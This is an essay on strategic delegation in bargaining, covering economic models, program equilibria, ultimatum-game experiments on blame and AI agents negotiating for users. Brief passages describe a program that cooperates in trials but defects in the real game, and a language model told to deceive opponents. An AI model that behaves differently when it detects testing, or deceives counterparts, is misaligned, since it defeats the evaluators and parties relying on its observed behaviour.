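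Fershtman and Judd doubt that owners would often use such rigid orders. Owners usually hire managers to respond to market conditions they can't foresee, and a manager ordered to produce a fixed output can't do that. If demand is uncertain enough, an owner would rather leave the manager some discretion, and a rival can then influence how the manager uses it.

### When the other side can't see the instructions

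Suppose firm 2 knows that firm 1 has a manager but can't see her contract. If firm 2 expected her to get a bonus of 3, it would produce 3. Firm 1's owner could then earn more by secretly dropping the bonus and telling the manager to maximise profit. She would produce 4.5 instead of 6, and firm 1 would earn 20.25 instead of 18. Firm 2 can work this out, so it doesn't believe in the bonus and doesn't cut its output. The only equilibrium is for both firms to produce 4, and the owner gains nothing by using a manager.

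Katz (1991) proved in *Game-Playing Agents* that if nobody outside can see the contract, hiring an agent doesn't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game. The result assumes that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems between an employer and an agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that the employer adopts to make the agent work hard or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a firm might pay its sales staff by volume because it can't watch how hard they work. A competitor who understands this can expect aggressive selling even without seeing the contract.

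The argument against hidden contracts has another gap. A game can have several Nash equilibria, some of which rest on threats that a player wouldn't carry out in person. A delegate could make such a threat believable without creating any new equilibrium. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) explores this with a small ultimatum game. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses the amounts. In person, the responder would accept either offer, so the proposer makes the low one.

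The responder may instead hire a delegate on one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the delegate's fee only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays it for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and gets the high offer. This is worthwhile if the fee and other hiring costs total less than $4. The proposer has no use for a delegate because it has nothing more to win.

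If the proposer can see the delegate but not the contract, a low offer earns $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer earns $1 from either. The proposer makes the low offer if the chance that the delegate is weak is above one in five. This allows two stable outcomes. In one, proposers assume any delegate is probably weak, and responders don't hire one. In the other, responders hire tough delegates and proposers make high offers.

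Koçkesen and Ok argue that the second is more reasonable. Nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts $1, because the responder could have accepted $1 without paying anyone. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore infer that the contract is tough. Koçkesen and Ok extend this argument to a broad class of games in which one side moves after seeing the other's move. The delegating side will hire someone if the cost is low enough and there is an equilibrium in which the other side responds sensibly and the delegating side gets more than it would in person.

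This argument works only if the hiring is visible and has no other explanation. Katz's model doesn't include a visible choice of whether to delegate, so both results can be correct. A customer who reaches a call centre learns little about how tough the company means to be, because the company would have hired staff to answer the telephone anyway. The argument also doesn't help the owner in the duopoly, where competition in outputs has only one Nash equilibrium and a hidden bonus therefore can't lead to a better one.

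### Tearing up the contract

Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody changes the contract once the game has begun. Suppose the proposer makes the low offer to a tough delegate anyway. If the delegate rejects it, the responder gets nothing and still has to pay the fee. The responder and the delegate could both gain by replacing the contract with one that lets the delegate accept, and sharing the extra $1. A proposer who expects this will make the low offer.

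Schelling had noticed the same problem with the buyer's $5,000 bet. The seller can find the person who took the other side of the bet and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. That person will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so they would accept almost any payment. The bet moves the negotiation to somebody else, which helps the buyer only if that person is hard to reach or has less reason to concede. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

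Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show that ignorance can have the same effect. In their ultimatum game, the responder gets 1 from a low offer and 3 from a high one. She plays the game herself, but first signs a contract to pay a third party a fee if she accepts and 1 less than that fee if she rejects. She then loses nothing by rejecting a low offer, because the lower fee makes up for the 1 she gives up.

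If the third party can see the offers, the contract is useless, because she and the third party both gain by changing it once a low offer arrives. But if the third party sees only whether she accepts, it can't tell whether she got a low offer or got a high one and wants to pay less. It may therefore refuse to change the contract, and the proposer, expecting this, makes the high offer. She comes out ahead if the fee is less than 2.

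| Contract in this game | What the proposer may offer |
|---|---|
| The proposer sees it and nobody can change it | High only |
| The proposer can't see it and nobody can change it | High or low |
| The parties can change it, and both see the offer | Low only |
| The parties can change it, but the third party can't see the offer | High or low |

The device doesn't work everywhere. In a version of Battle of the Sexes where one person sees the other's choice before choosing, Gerratana and Koçkesen find that renegotiable contracts have no effect, even when the third party is ignorant. They also describe earlier work by Mathias Dewatripont on a firm that signs a labour contract to keep a competitor out of its market. That contract could survive because, by the time the firm and the union could renegotiate, the firm had learned something the union didn't know.

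A stone avoids this problem because nobody can renegotiate with it. But its maker may still be able to remove it and bargain in person. The stone is worth sending only if the other side believes the maker can't or won't do this.

### What the buyer's agent brings to the table

Schelling's house example can also show which parts of a maker's bargaining position pass to the agent. Suppose the seller would take as little as $15,000, and that in person she and the buyer would meet halfway at $17,500. The buyer would then gain $2,500. An agent that can offer no more than $16,000 gains him $4,000 if she accepts that price and nothing if she doesn't. Sending the agent is therefore better only if the chance that she accepts is above 62.5%.

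The agent inherits the buyer's alternatives. If an identical house is for sale at $18,000, a refusal leaves the buyer with a gain of $2,000 instead of nothing, even if the agent doesn't know about that house. If the seller knows about it, she may also be more willing to accept, because she can't expect the buyer to return with more than $18,000.

The agent can also draw on the buyer's resources and backing. The seller will sign because the buyer has the money and a court would hold the buyer to the agreement. The same agent with the same orders would fail if it represented somebody bankrupt.

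The agent doesn't inherit the buyer's flexibility. If another bidder is prepared to pay $16,500, the buyer in person could go slightly higher and gain nearly $3,500, while the agent has to drop out. The agent also lacks much of what the buyer knows. An agent who was never told the figure of $20,000 can't reveal it. But if the buyer would pay an extra $1,000 to move in before winter, an agent who doesn't know this can't tell that the seller's offer of an early move for $500 is a bargain.

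The agent also doesn't share the buyer's preferences. An agent whose commission depends only on completing the sale has little reason to spend an afternoon getting the price down from $16,000 to $15,500, so the buyer tends to pay the full limit. Different preferences can also help, as with Schelling's insurance company, which cares about a reputation that the driver doesn't have.

An agent whose orders are visible to the other side may have a stronger bargaining position than its maker, because it can make commitments that its maker can't. If an agent always had exactly its maker's position, the owner in the duopoly could not have raised profits from 16 to 18. Lee's claim that anyone who deals with a made agent is really dealing with its maker is therefore only partly right. The maker does receive the gains and bear the losses, and its alternatives determine how much it loses if there is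 no deal. The claim comes much closer to the truth when the other side can't see the agent's orders, because the other side can then only ask what the maker would have wanted.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program can be a delegate that the other side can inspect almost completely. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, each program reads the other's code, and the programs then choose the moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

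Tennenholtz's best-known example, now called CliqueBot, plays the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies earn 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, which is impossible when players choose their moves directly.

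The same method would solve the two firms' problem. Each owner could submit a program that produces 3 if the other program is identical and otherwise produces 12, which drives the price to zero. Two copies earn 18 each, and an owner who submits anything else against this program earns nothing. The managers' sales bonuses were also visible, but they didn't depend on the other manager's contract. When an agent's behaviour can depend on the other agent's instructions, both makers have a way to reward restraint.

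Programs that can read each other can still produce an unfair split. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) explains, Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the other could limit them to. In the demand game, both players might submit a program that asks for $9 in the first seat and $1 in the second if the texts match, and for all $10 if they don't. The second player can't improve on $1 by sending another program, but an even split would be just as stable. The minimum a player will accept does come from the maker, since someone with a $3 offer elsewhere won't take less than $3 here, whatever program they send. Above that minimum, the split depends on which programs the players expect from each other.

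Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically will fail to cooperate if one has an extra space. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually does whatever the other program would do against it. It sometimes cooperates without running a simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. If it does so 5% of the time, a chain of simulations between two copies lasts about twenty steps on average and ends in cooperation, so both earn 3. An opponent that always defects earns about 1.2. The method can handle code that is hard to interpret, because it only has to run the code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that with three players, each simulation may start two more, so the simulations can multiply faster than they finish.

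Programs can also reason about each other's code. Suppose one program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and another cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that when these two play each other, the first defects and the second cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and the first never cooperates with a defector. The first program's maker gets 5 points and the second's gets nothing, because without a proof the first program defects and the second cooperates.

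AI systems make it more practical to send an agent that the other side can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every other name in the code was scrambled too. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote programs to play against each other and could read its opponent's previous program. When told to deceive where that would help, it did not do much better than its opponents.

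An opponent who reads a program also needs to know that it is the one that will play, and that it will behave as expected in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues prove a result close to Katz's. Suppose each player can always find a substitute program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then the programs can reach only the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes (those without randomisation) that the players could have reached by choosing moves themselves. Testing a program is not enough to rule this out, because if the program can tell a trial from the real negotiation, its maker can have it cooperate in every trial and defect in the negotiation. An opponent who has seen only the trials then has no more reason to trust the program than to trust its maker.

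## Do people and AI agents treat a delegate's offer as its maker's?

Nesov's argument implies that a responder should accept $1 from a rock that nobody placed but often refuse it from a rock that somebody sent. Experimenters have put people in both situations. In some experiments, dice or a computer made the unfair offer. In others, one participant made it on behalf of another who would profit from it.

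Studies usually compare bargaining through a delegate with an ordinary ultimatum game between two people. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers in the ordinary game offer 40% to 50% of the money on average. People often refuse much smaller offers, as the acceptance rates given earlier show. Chimpanzees come much closer to accepting any offer above zero, so a $9 rock would do well against them. Refusal rates among people vary a lot between experiments, so the most useful studies include both offers made through a delegate and offers made directly by a person.

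### Offers from dice and computers

In an early comparison, *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) found that responders accepted small offers more often when a random device had made them than when a person with a stake in the outcome had. *Sense of Fairness or Hunger for Revenge* (Ormos and Timotity, 2023) quotes Blount's conclusion that people facing random offers mostly maximised their own payoff. A random device is a reasonable stand-in for a natural rock, since no refusal can change what it does.

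In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) found two problems with Blount's method. Participants in the human condition had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned their role, so they, unlike participants in the random condition, had to imagine themselves as the proposer. In one treatment, the experimenters also led participants to believe that other people had made proposals the experimenters had written, and some participants may have guessed this.

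Sanfey and colleagues (2003) used a computer instead of a random device in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. Each of 19 participants met ten people, then responded in a brain scanner to 20 proposals for splitting $10, ten seemingly from those people and ten from a computer. Each set had five offers of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. Participants accepted every $5 offer, but they refused offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. The $2 and $1 offers that seemed to come from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, than the same offers from the computer.

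These participants had no reason to refuse in order to get better offers later, because they knew that they would play each person only once and that no partner would learn how they had treated the others. The researchers had fixed the offers in advance, so the people hadn't really chosen them either. The computer was not playing for anyone, so the result shows how people treat something like a natural rock, not how they would treat a computer whose owner would collect the $9. The result also fits the earlier finding that people who know they face a program can give in to extortion.

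Falk and colleagues compared how people respond to a move another player chose and to one set by dice, keeping everything else the same. Two players start with 12 points each. The first can take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, which the experimenters triple. The second can then reward the first, or spend points to take away three times as many from the first. In one version, the first player chose the move. In the other, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of the second player to set the move. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. Second players in both versions saw those frequencies, so neither group had reason to expect harsher treatment than the other.

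| | First player chose the move | Dice determined the move |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the response on a first player who took 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Average effect of the response on a first player who gave 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |
| Second players who never rewarded or punished anything | 0% | 30% |

There were 33 second players in the first version and 23 in the second. The median response to the dice was to do nothing, whatever the roll. But some people punished harsh rolls and rewarded generous ones, so an unequal result bothers some people even when nobody chose it. A few people would therefore refuse an unequal offer from a natural rock, even though refusing would benefit nobody.

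Ormos and Timotity tried to separate a dislike of unequal outcomes from a wish to reciprocate. They had 178 graduate students respond to an offered share of an imaginary $100 and then make their own offer. One group knew their offer would go to the person who had made the first one, while the other knew it would go to someone picked at random. Students reciprocated generous and mean offers when they could reach the person responsible. Once the researchers controlled for this, the unfairness of the offer a student received had no significant effect on the student's next offer. This is weaker evidence than the dice experiment because no real money was at stake. The random group were also business students and the other group engineering students, so the two may have differed from the start.

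### Proposers who could not offer more

People are more lenient toward a proposer whom the rules prevent from offering more. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, proposers chose between an 8–2 split in their own favor and one alternative. Responders rejected the 8–2 split 44% of the time when the alternative was 5–5, but only 9% of the time when it was 10–0.

In the first case, proposers who asked for 8 therefore averaged 4.48 points, less than the 5 they would have kept if they had offered an even split and the responder had accepted. In the second, where they couldn't offer an even split, they averaged 7.28. Part of this difference may be because responders were rewarding proposers for choosing 8–2 over 10–0, which is relatively kind. But van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, report a similar effect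 for a 9–1 split when the rules force the proposer to be unfair.

This gives people a reason to look constrained. Falk and colleagues point out that politicians and business leaders often say there is no alternative, because people don't read bad intentions into a decision that nobody could have made differently. The maker of a $9 rock can truthfully say that the rock can't offer more than $1, but the maker could have offered more by not sending the rock.

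Offers also depend on how the proposer got the role. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which participants bid for the two roles. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders, and then offered about a third of the money instead of half. Some bargainers evidently consider what each side paid for its role when judging whether a split is fair.

### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

People seem to refuse most when refusing could influence somebody's decision, which looks like deterrence. The impunity game tests this interpretation. It is an ultimatum game, except that the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses and gets nothing, so a proposer who foresees a refusal still has no financial reason to offer more.

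Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers even when the proposer lost nothing by it, compared with 60% to 70% in the standard ultimatum game. About as many refused in a private version of the no-loss game, where refusing could not show the proposer their anger. If the rates in the no-loss and standard games are comparable, about half of the refusals in the standard game would have happened even if the proposer had nothing to lose.

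Yamagishi and colleagues think that anger and moral disgust make people disregard the immediate consequences of their actions, which in the long run preserves their integrity and gives them a reputation for reliably behaving this way. Deterrence could then help explain why people have these emotions, even if they aren't trying to deter anyone when they refuse an offer.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game. Each of the ten sessions had 14 to 18 participants, who changed partners after each of 48 rounds. Half were proposers, who could offer either an even split or an 80–20 split. Only the responders knew which game a round was, so unfair offers were about equally common in both.

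Participants also reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused. Some wore electrodes that measured activity in their frowning muscles, which did not predict refusal either. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse mainly when doing so will punish the proposer or make the outcome more equal.

Differences between the two experiments might explain the gap. Yamagishi's team thought an older impunity experiment had low refusal rates because it did not use the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few refusals. They suggest that participants in Yamagishi's experiments may have doubted that a real proposer was affected, because those experiments controlled the number of unfair offers or asked for decisions in advance.

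Other evidence supports part of each position. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* reports that people refused unfair offers more often in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports that refusals were more common in public but stayed significantly above zero in private, where they could not affect anyone's reputation. Together, these experiments suggest that a substantial minority of ordinary refusals, perhaps as many as half, have nothing to do with deterrence. Buskens and colleagues found a share of about a fifth, using a design in which people really did make all the offers.

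The other refusals don't prove that people were thinking about deterrence. Buskens and colleagues told proposers nothing about responders' reactions until all 48 rounds were over, and then gave them only their total score, so a refusal could not teach a proposer to be fairer in the next round. Responders could still have refused as part of a policy that proposers expected from the start, or simply because they wanted to see an unfair proposer get nothing, and the experiment can't distinguish between these motives.

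Accepting two in three 80–20 offers was slightly too lenient a policy, because these offers then earned the proposer an average of 53% of the money, a little more than an even split would. Under the probabilistic rule described earlier, responders would have refused slightly more than 37.5% of them.

### When somebody else makes the offer

The dice and computers in these experiments did not act on anyone's behalf. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let the proposer in an ultimatum game use a delegate. The proposer's share went up, both when the rules required a delegate and when using one was optional, so responders did not treat the delegate's offer exactly as they would have treated the proposer's own. The theory of delegation doesn't explain this gain, because the delegate was not a commitment device.

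When proposers could openly pay their delegates to make unfair offers, responders became more willing to accept those offers. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, suggest that this may be because a refusal also cost the delegate the incentive payment. Responders may have known that the offer was the proposer's and accepted it to avoid hurting the delegate. They would not have this reason to accept an offer delivered by a stone, because a stone loses nothing when the offer is refused.

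In this experiment, responders who used a delegate the proposer could not observe got a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that proposers should infer the opposite, since nobody would pay for a delegate who gives in.

If responders go easier on delegated offers, proposers have an incentive to pretend they delegated. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer could hand the decision to a third party and could send the responder a message about who had made it, which the responder could not check. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed the third party had.

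### Who gets punished

Bartling and Fischbacher let people punish the delegate and the person who had delegated separately. This shows whom they blamed more directly than an ultimatum game, where a responder can only refuse the whole deal. In their main experiment, a first player, a possible delegate and two receivers had 20 points to share. The fair split gave each of them 5. The unfair split gave the first player and the delegate 9 each, and the receivers 1 each. The first player could choose a split or leave the choice to the delegate, who then had to choose. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the others. After an unfair split, that 1 point was all the receiver had.

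The experiment involved 920 students in Zurich across seven versions. In one version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the delegate or second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
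| The die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When the first player delegated to a person, the receivers aimed most of their punishment at the delegate. The first player and the delegate together lost about 5 points whether or not the first player delegated. The receivers did not treat the delegate's choice as the first player's own.

This made delegation profitable. First players averaged 5.93 points after punishment when they delegated, compared with 4.80 when they chose the fair split themselves and 4.73 when they chose the unfair one. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split. If receivers had punished first players as heavily for a delegate's unfair choice as for a direct one, and delegates had behaved the same, delegating would have averaged about 4.75 points by these figures. That is slightly less than first players earned by choosing the fair split themselves, so treating the delegate's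 choice as the maker's would have been just enough to remove the incentive to delegate in this game.

Many first players saw the advantage of delegating. The share who delegated rose from 17% when receivers could not punish to 56% when they could. In another version, 96 students played ten rounds with changing partners. Delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish the first player more. Each receiver had little to gain from doing so, since a first player punished for delegating would probably play with somebody else next.

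Using a die shielded first players from blame less than using a human delegate did. First players who left the choice to the die and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for those who chose that split directly in the same version. So they kept nearly two thirds of the blame, while those who used a human delegate kept less than a third. This is the best evidence here that people hold the person who chose to use a simple mechanism responsible for its result. But they still blamed first players less for using the die than for choosing the unfair split directly, and using the die was more profitable than choosing either split.

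Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility, under which each player is responsible for the unfair split in proportion to how much their move raised its probability. In the main version, 14 of 36 groups ended with the unfair split, so its probability was 39% before anyone had moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's choice raised it to 100%. The measure should be calculated from the receivers' beliefs, but if these frequencies are used instead, the first player is responsible for 2% of the result and the delegate for 98%. The receivers directed about a quarter of the punishment at the first player, far more than 2%.

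In a version where the first player could only choose the fair split or delegate, the chance of the unfair split was 50% at the start and 64% after delegation. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, the first player's responsibility was therefore 29%. The first player's actual share of the punishment was 35%. Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

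The same measure supports Nesov when applied to a rock. Once somebody has sent a rock that always demands $9, the unfair demand is certain and the rock can't make it more likely, so all the responsibility falls on the sender. By this measure, a delegate can be responsible only if it had a real chance of being fair.

People don't apply this idea consistently, however. In a follow-up experiment, the first player could leave the choice to an intermediary who had only unfair splits to choose from. By the measure, the first player should have taken all the blame. But first players who used the intermediary lost less to punishment and earned more than those who chose an unfair split directly. The intermediary was punished more than when the first player had chosen. This extra blame disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw, so apparently having any choice was enough to attract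 blame, even when none of the options was fair.

Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman in which the first player could share $10 with a recipient directly, or take some or all of the money from an intermediary who was supposed to share it. First players who took the whole $10 from the intermediary left nothing to share, yet an observer punished them less than those who simply kept the money. The observer could punish only the first player, so blaming the intermediary can't be the whole explanation.

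These experiments measure how strangers who will not meet again assign blame after the event. The results show that a maker facing ordinary people can do better by sending somebody else, and that a delegate who seems to make choices deflects more blame from the maker than a die does. The experiments don't establish that people are right to excuse makers, or that they would keep doing so if the same maker came back with another delegate.

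### AI agents that negotiate for someone

An AI agent that bargains for a person is a machine, like Sanfey's computer, but a person profits from its offers and, like a human delegate, it appears to make choices. If responders treat it like Sanfey's computer, they will accept bad offers from it, and its user will gain the natural rock's advantage. If they treat it like the die, they will mostly blame the user. If they treat it like a human delegate, they may blame the agent, which has no money to lose, and let the user keep the profit.

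An experiment could combine the existing designs to find out which of these happens. Responders would receive the same $2 offer from a person, from a computer that nobody profits from, or from an AI agent whose user keeps the other $8. If people see the agent's offer as its user's, they should refuse it about as often as the person's offer. If they respond only to the agent and ignore its user, they should refuse it about as often as the computer's offer.

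This question matters more as companies start to use AI agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect organisations' agents to deal increasingly with those of customers, partners and suppliers, including agents the organisations know nothing about. They describe an agent as a language model plus software that gives it access to tools and turns its output into actions. A developer trains the model, and the organisation using the agent gives it instructions, so the agent may have several makers.

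If the agent's demands come from its instructions, a refusal might influence the organisation's decision. If they come from habits the model acquired in training, every organisation using that model may make similar demands, and a refusal has to influence either the developer or the organisation's choice of model. An experimenter could tell these two sources apart by giving different instructions to the same model, and then the same instructions to different models. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt and can lose track of a task over a long context. An offer may therefore reflect neither the organisation's intentions nor any settled habit of the model.

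Some agents also need a person's approval to close a deal. They can't commit their user to a hard demand, because the other side can wait for that person to reconsider.

A party with a weaker model doesn't always get a worse deal. In the contract example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, a strong model makes the contract more valuable to both sides, but only the party using the model pays for it. The table shows what each party has left after paying for its agent, when the first party always uses a cheap model.

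| Second party's agent | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 4.62 | 3.85 |
| Strong model | 4.84 | 2.24 |
| Cheap model with a market-price tool | 3.90 | 3.90 |

The first party does best when the other side pays for the better model. The price tool raises its user's payoff by only 0.05 and lowers the first party's by 0.72, so a platform that banned it would raise their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these payoffs to illustrate a problem, so the example shows that such a result is possible, but not how often it occurs.

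In another of their invented examples, two users' agents communicate in either free-form language or a fixed format. One user has a powerful model and prefers free-form language. The other has a more limited model, pays more to process language and prefers the fixed format. If both agents use free-form language, the first user gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats don't match, each user loses 2.

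A platform could determine the outcome by promising a bonus of 8 to any user whose agent uses free-form language when the other user's agent does not. Each user then does better by choosing free-form language, whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and the platform never pays the bonus. The user with the limited model gets 3 because of the platform's rule, regardless of how well the agents bargain.

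Without such a rule, the limited model could be an advantage. Suppose it can't handle free-form language at all, and the other user knows this. That user will get 3 by switching to the fixed format or lose 2 by using free-form language, so they do better to switch. The user with the limited model then gets 5, for the same reason that the stone on the accelerator makes the other driver swerve.

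## When is the maker beyond the reach of your refusal?

Someone who picks an agent because it will hold out for a better deal has considered how the other side will respond, so a known habit of refusing such agents can change their choice. But some makers never consider the response, and natural selection, which also makes agents, can't. In the example of the $9 rocks, accepting just under five times in nine beat always yielding only when more than a tenth of the meetings involved rocks whose makers would act differently because of that policy. A maker who would have done the same anyway counts as a natural rock, even if the maker is clever.

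### Makers who commit in ignorance

On 13 April 2025, Lee still gave the solution in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* a 75% chance of working. Three days later, Lee found a possible flaw. The solution assumed that nobody can influence you acausally until you deliberately simulate them, so each side can settle on a roughly fair demand before looking at the other. But a responder who normally refuses rocks might make one exception and yield to anyone who became a rock before learning that the responder would do this.

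The exception gets the responder $1 instead of nothing, and it can't tempt anyone to become a rock, because anyone who was tempted by it wouldn't qualify. But if every responder makes this exception, a maker who commits to $9 without thinking about responders gets $9, while one who commits after working out that this would pay gets refused. Becoming a rock may then be the winning strategy, but only for makers who don't know that it is, and commitment races might be a serious problem after all.

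The exception is correct by the one-in-ten test when the maker really is ignorant. Refusing can't have influenced that maker, so the rock counts as natural and the responder should take the $1. How often the exception applies depends on how many makers are ignorant in this sense.

A maker can know something about responders without simulating them. Lee came to think that even a simple mind might be able to imagine part of a complex one's reasoning. To choose between a $9 rock and an even split, a maker needs only a rough idea of how often responders accept $1. The rock earns more only if they accept more than five ninths of the time, so a maker who guesses 50% will offer an even split. If makers might guess ten percentage points too high, the responder has to leave a margin for error by accepting only about 45% of the time. This still beats always yielding if such makers account for more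 than about 12% of the meetings, compared with 10% when makers guess accurately.

Nesov replies that predictions about other players become "anti-inductive" when somebody exploits them, because the other players adapt over time and the predictions stop being true. If thoughtless makers do well against responders who yield, other makers may copy them, or may build rocks while taking care not to find out why rocks succeed. Someone who avoids learning how you respond because they suspect they would like the answer isn't ignorant in the sense the exception requires, since their decision not to look already depended on what they expected you to do. The same is true of someone who trains an ignorant apprentice to build rocks, and a responder who refuses in either case is punishing the decision to create the ignorance.

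Lee had allowed for some of this by saying that the exception would not bring more rocks "at least in the first round", and the first round might be the only one. The flaw therefore remains only for makers who commit once, with no idea how others respond, when nobody arranged their ignorance. These makers are gambling, because the same demand would earn nothing if responders refused. But a responder who meets one gains nothing by refusing, and usually can't check that the maker was as ignorant as it seems.

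### Demands of unknown origin

A maker who hides behind a rock has considered how you will respond. The rock was therefore made, even if you can't tell, and your refusal can still influence the maker. By the one-in-ten test, hiding works only while such makers are rare.

A maker can pass off a danger as natural more easily than a demand. Boulders and floods don't demand money, so an object that demands exactly $9 out of $10 almost certainly has a maker, or is the product of some process that rewards making demands. A maker who makes no demand needs another way to collect. For example, a tow-truck owner could secretly start landslides, and the stranded drivers would pay for a tow without suspecting a threat.

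Sometimes you know who made an offer but not what they stand to gain. Suppose somebody offers you $1 without saying whether they have $2, which would make it an even split, or $10. If you accept every $1 offer, people with $10 will pretend to have $2. If you accept $1 offers just under five times in nine, people with $10 do better to offer you $5. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the honest people who have $2 in place of the natural rocks, so this policy pays if more than a tenth of the people you meet have $10. But refusing a natural rock hurt only you, while refusing an honest person also costs them $1, and this policy does that almost half the time.

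Samin advised readers to refuse outright when they know nothing about the other side's payoffs. In this example, refusing every $1 offer is better than accepting them all only if more than a fifth of the people have $10. If people who really have only $1 can easily show you their money, you can do better by accepting $1 only from people who show it, because those who don't are probably hiding more.

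Uncertainty of this kind may make conflict unavoidable. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) modelled a population in which some agents make fixed demands and others adapt to what they expect their opponent to demand. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours agents who insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an even split. When the amount is uncertain enough, adaptable agents survive alongside agents with greedy fixed demands, and some bargains fail.

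### Why refusers need to be visible

Refusals can affect selection even when nothing predicts them. If more than four ninths of responders refuse $1, proposers who demand $9 average less than the $5 they would get by offering an even split. They then leave fewer descendants or attract fewer imitators, so greedy demands become rarer. But this helps all responders equally, including those who accept $1, while refusers lose $1 each time they refuse. Refusing will therefore usually die out unless refusers get better offers than other responders.

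In 1992, Güth and Yaari proposed studying this with an "indirect evolutionary approach", in which individuals act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and preferences spread according to the material success they bring. Someone with a taste for revenge refuses $1 because revenge feels better than a dollar. Material success includes the offers this taste attracts but not the pleasure of revenge. Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognise each other's preferences, so proposers offer $5 to the vengeful and $1 to everyone else, and vengefulness spreads. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) similarly used evolution to explain why people harm those who have harmed them, even though this can't undo the damage.

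Refusing can spread even if proposers only sometimes recognise refusers. Suppose refusers are rare, and a proposer recognises a responder's type with probability v. The proposer offers $5 to a recognised refuser and $1 to everyone else. Refusers then average 5v dollars and yielders get $1, so refusing spreads if v is above one fifth. Without recognition, refusers get nothing. Alger and Weibull (2019) reach a similar conclusion in their literature review, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. Evolution favours purely self-interested people only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When people know each other's preferences, pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games.

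Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, describe a related result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. When players are likely enough to observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, those with the largest total payoff, are stable. This is only weak protection against an unequal split, because dividing $10 into $9 and $1 gives the same total as dividing it evenly.

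When preferences are visible, agents also have a reason to fake them. A yielder who looks vengeful gets the $5 offers and can still take $1 when a proposer isn't fooled. If mimics become common enough, proposers will ignore the signs and offer everyone $1. Heller and Mohlin model this problem by letting the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Individuals can give up some of their payoff to become more sophisticated, which gives them some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and intentions. When neither player is deceived, both see each other's preferences.

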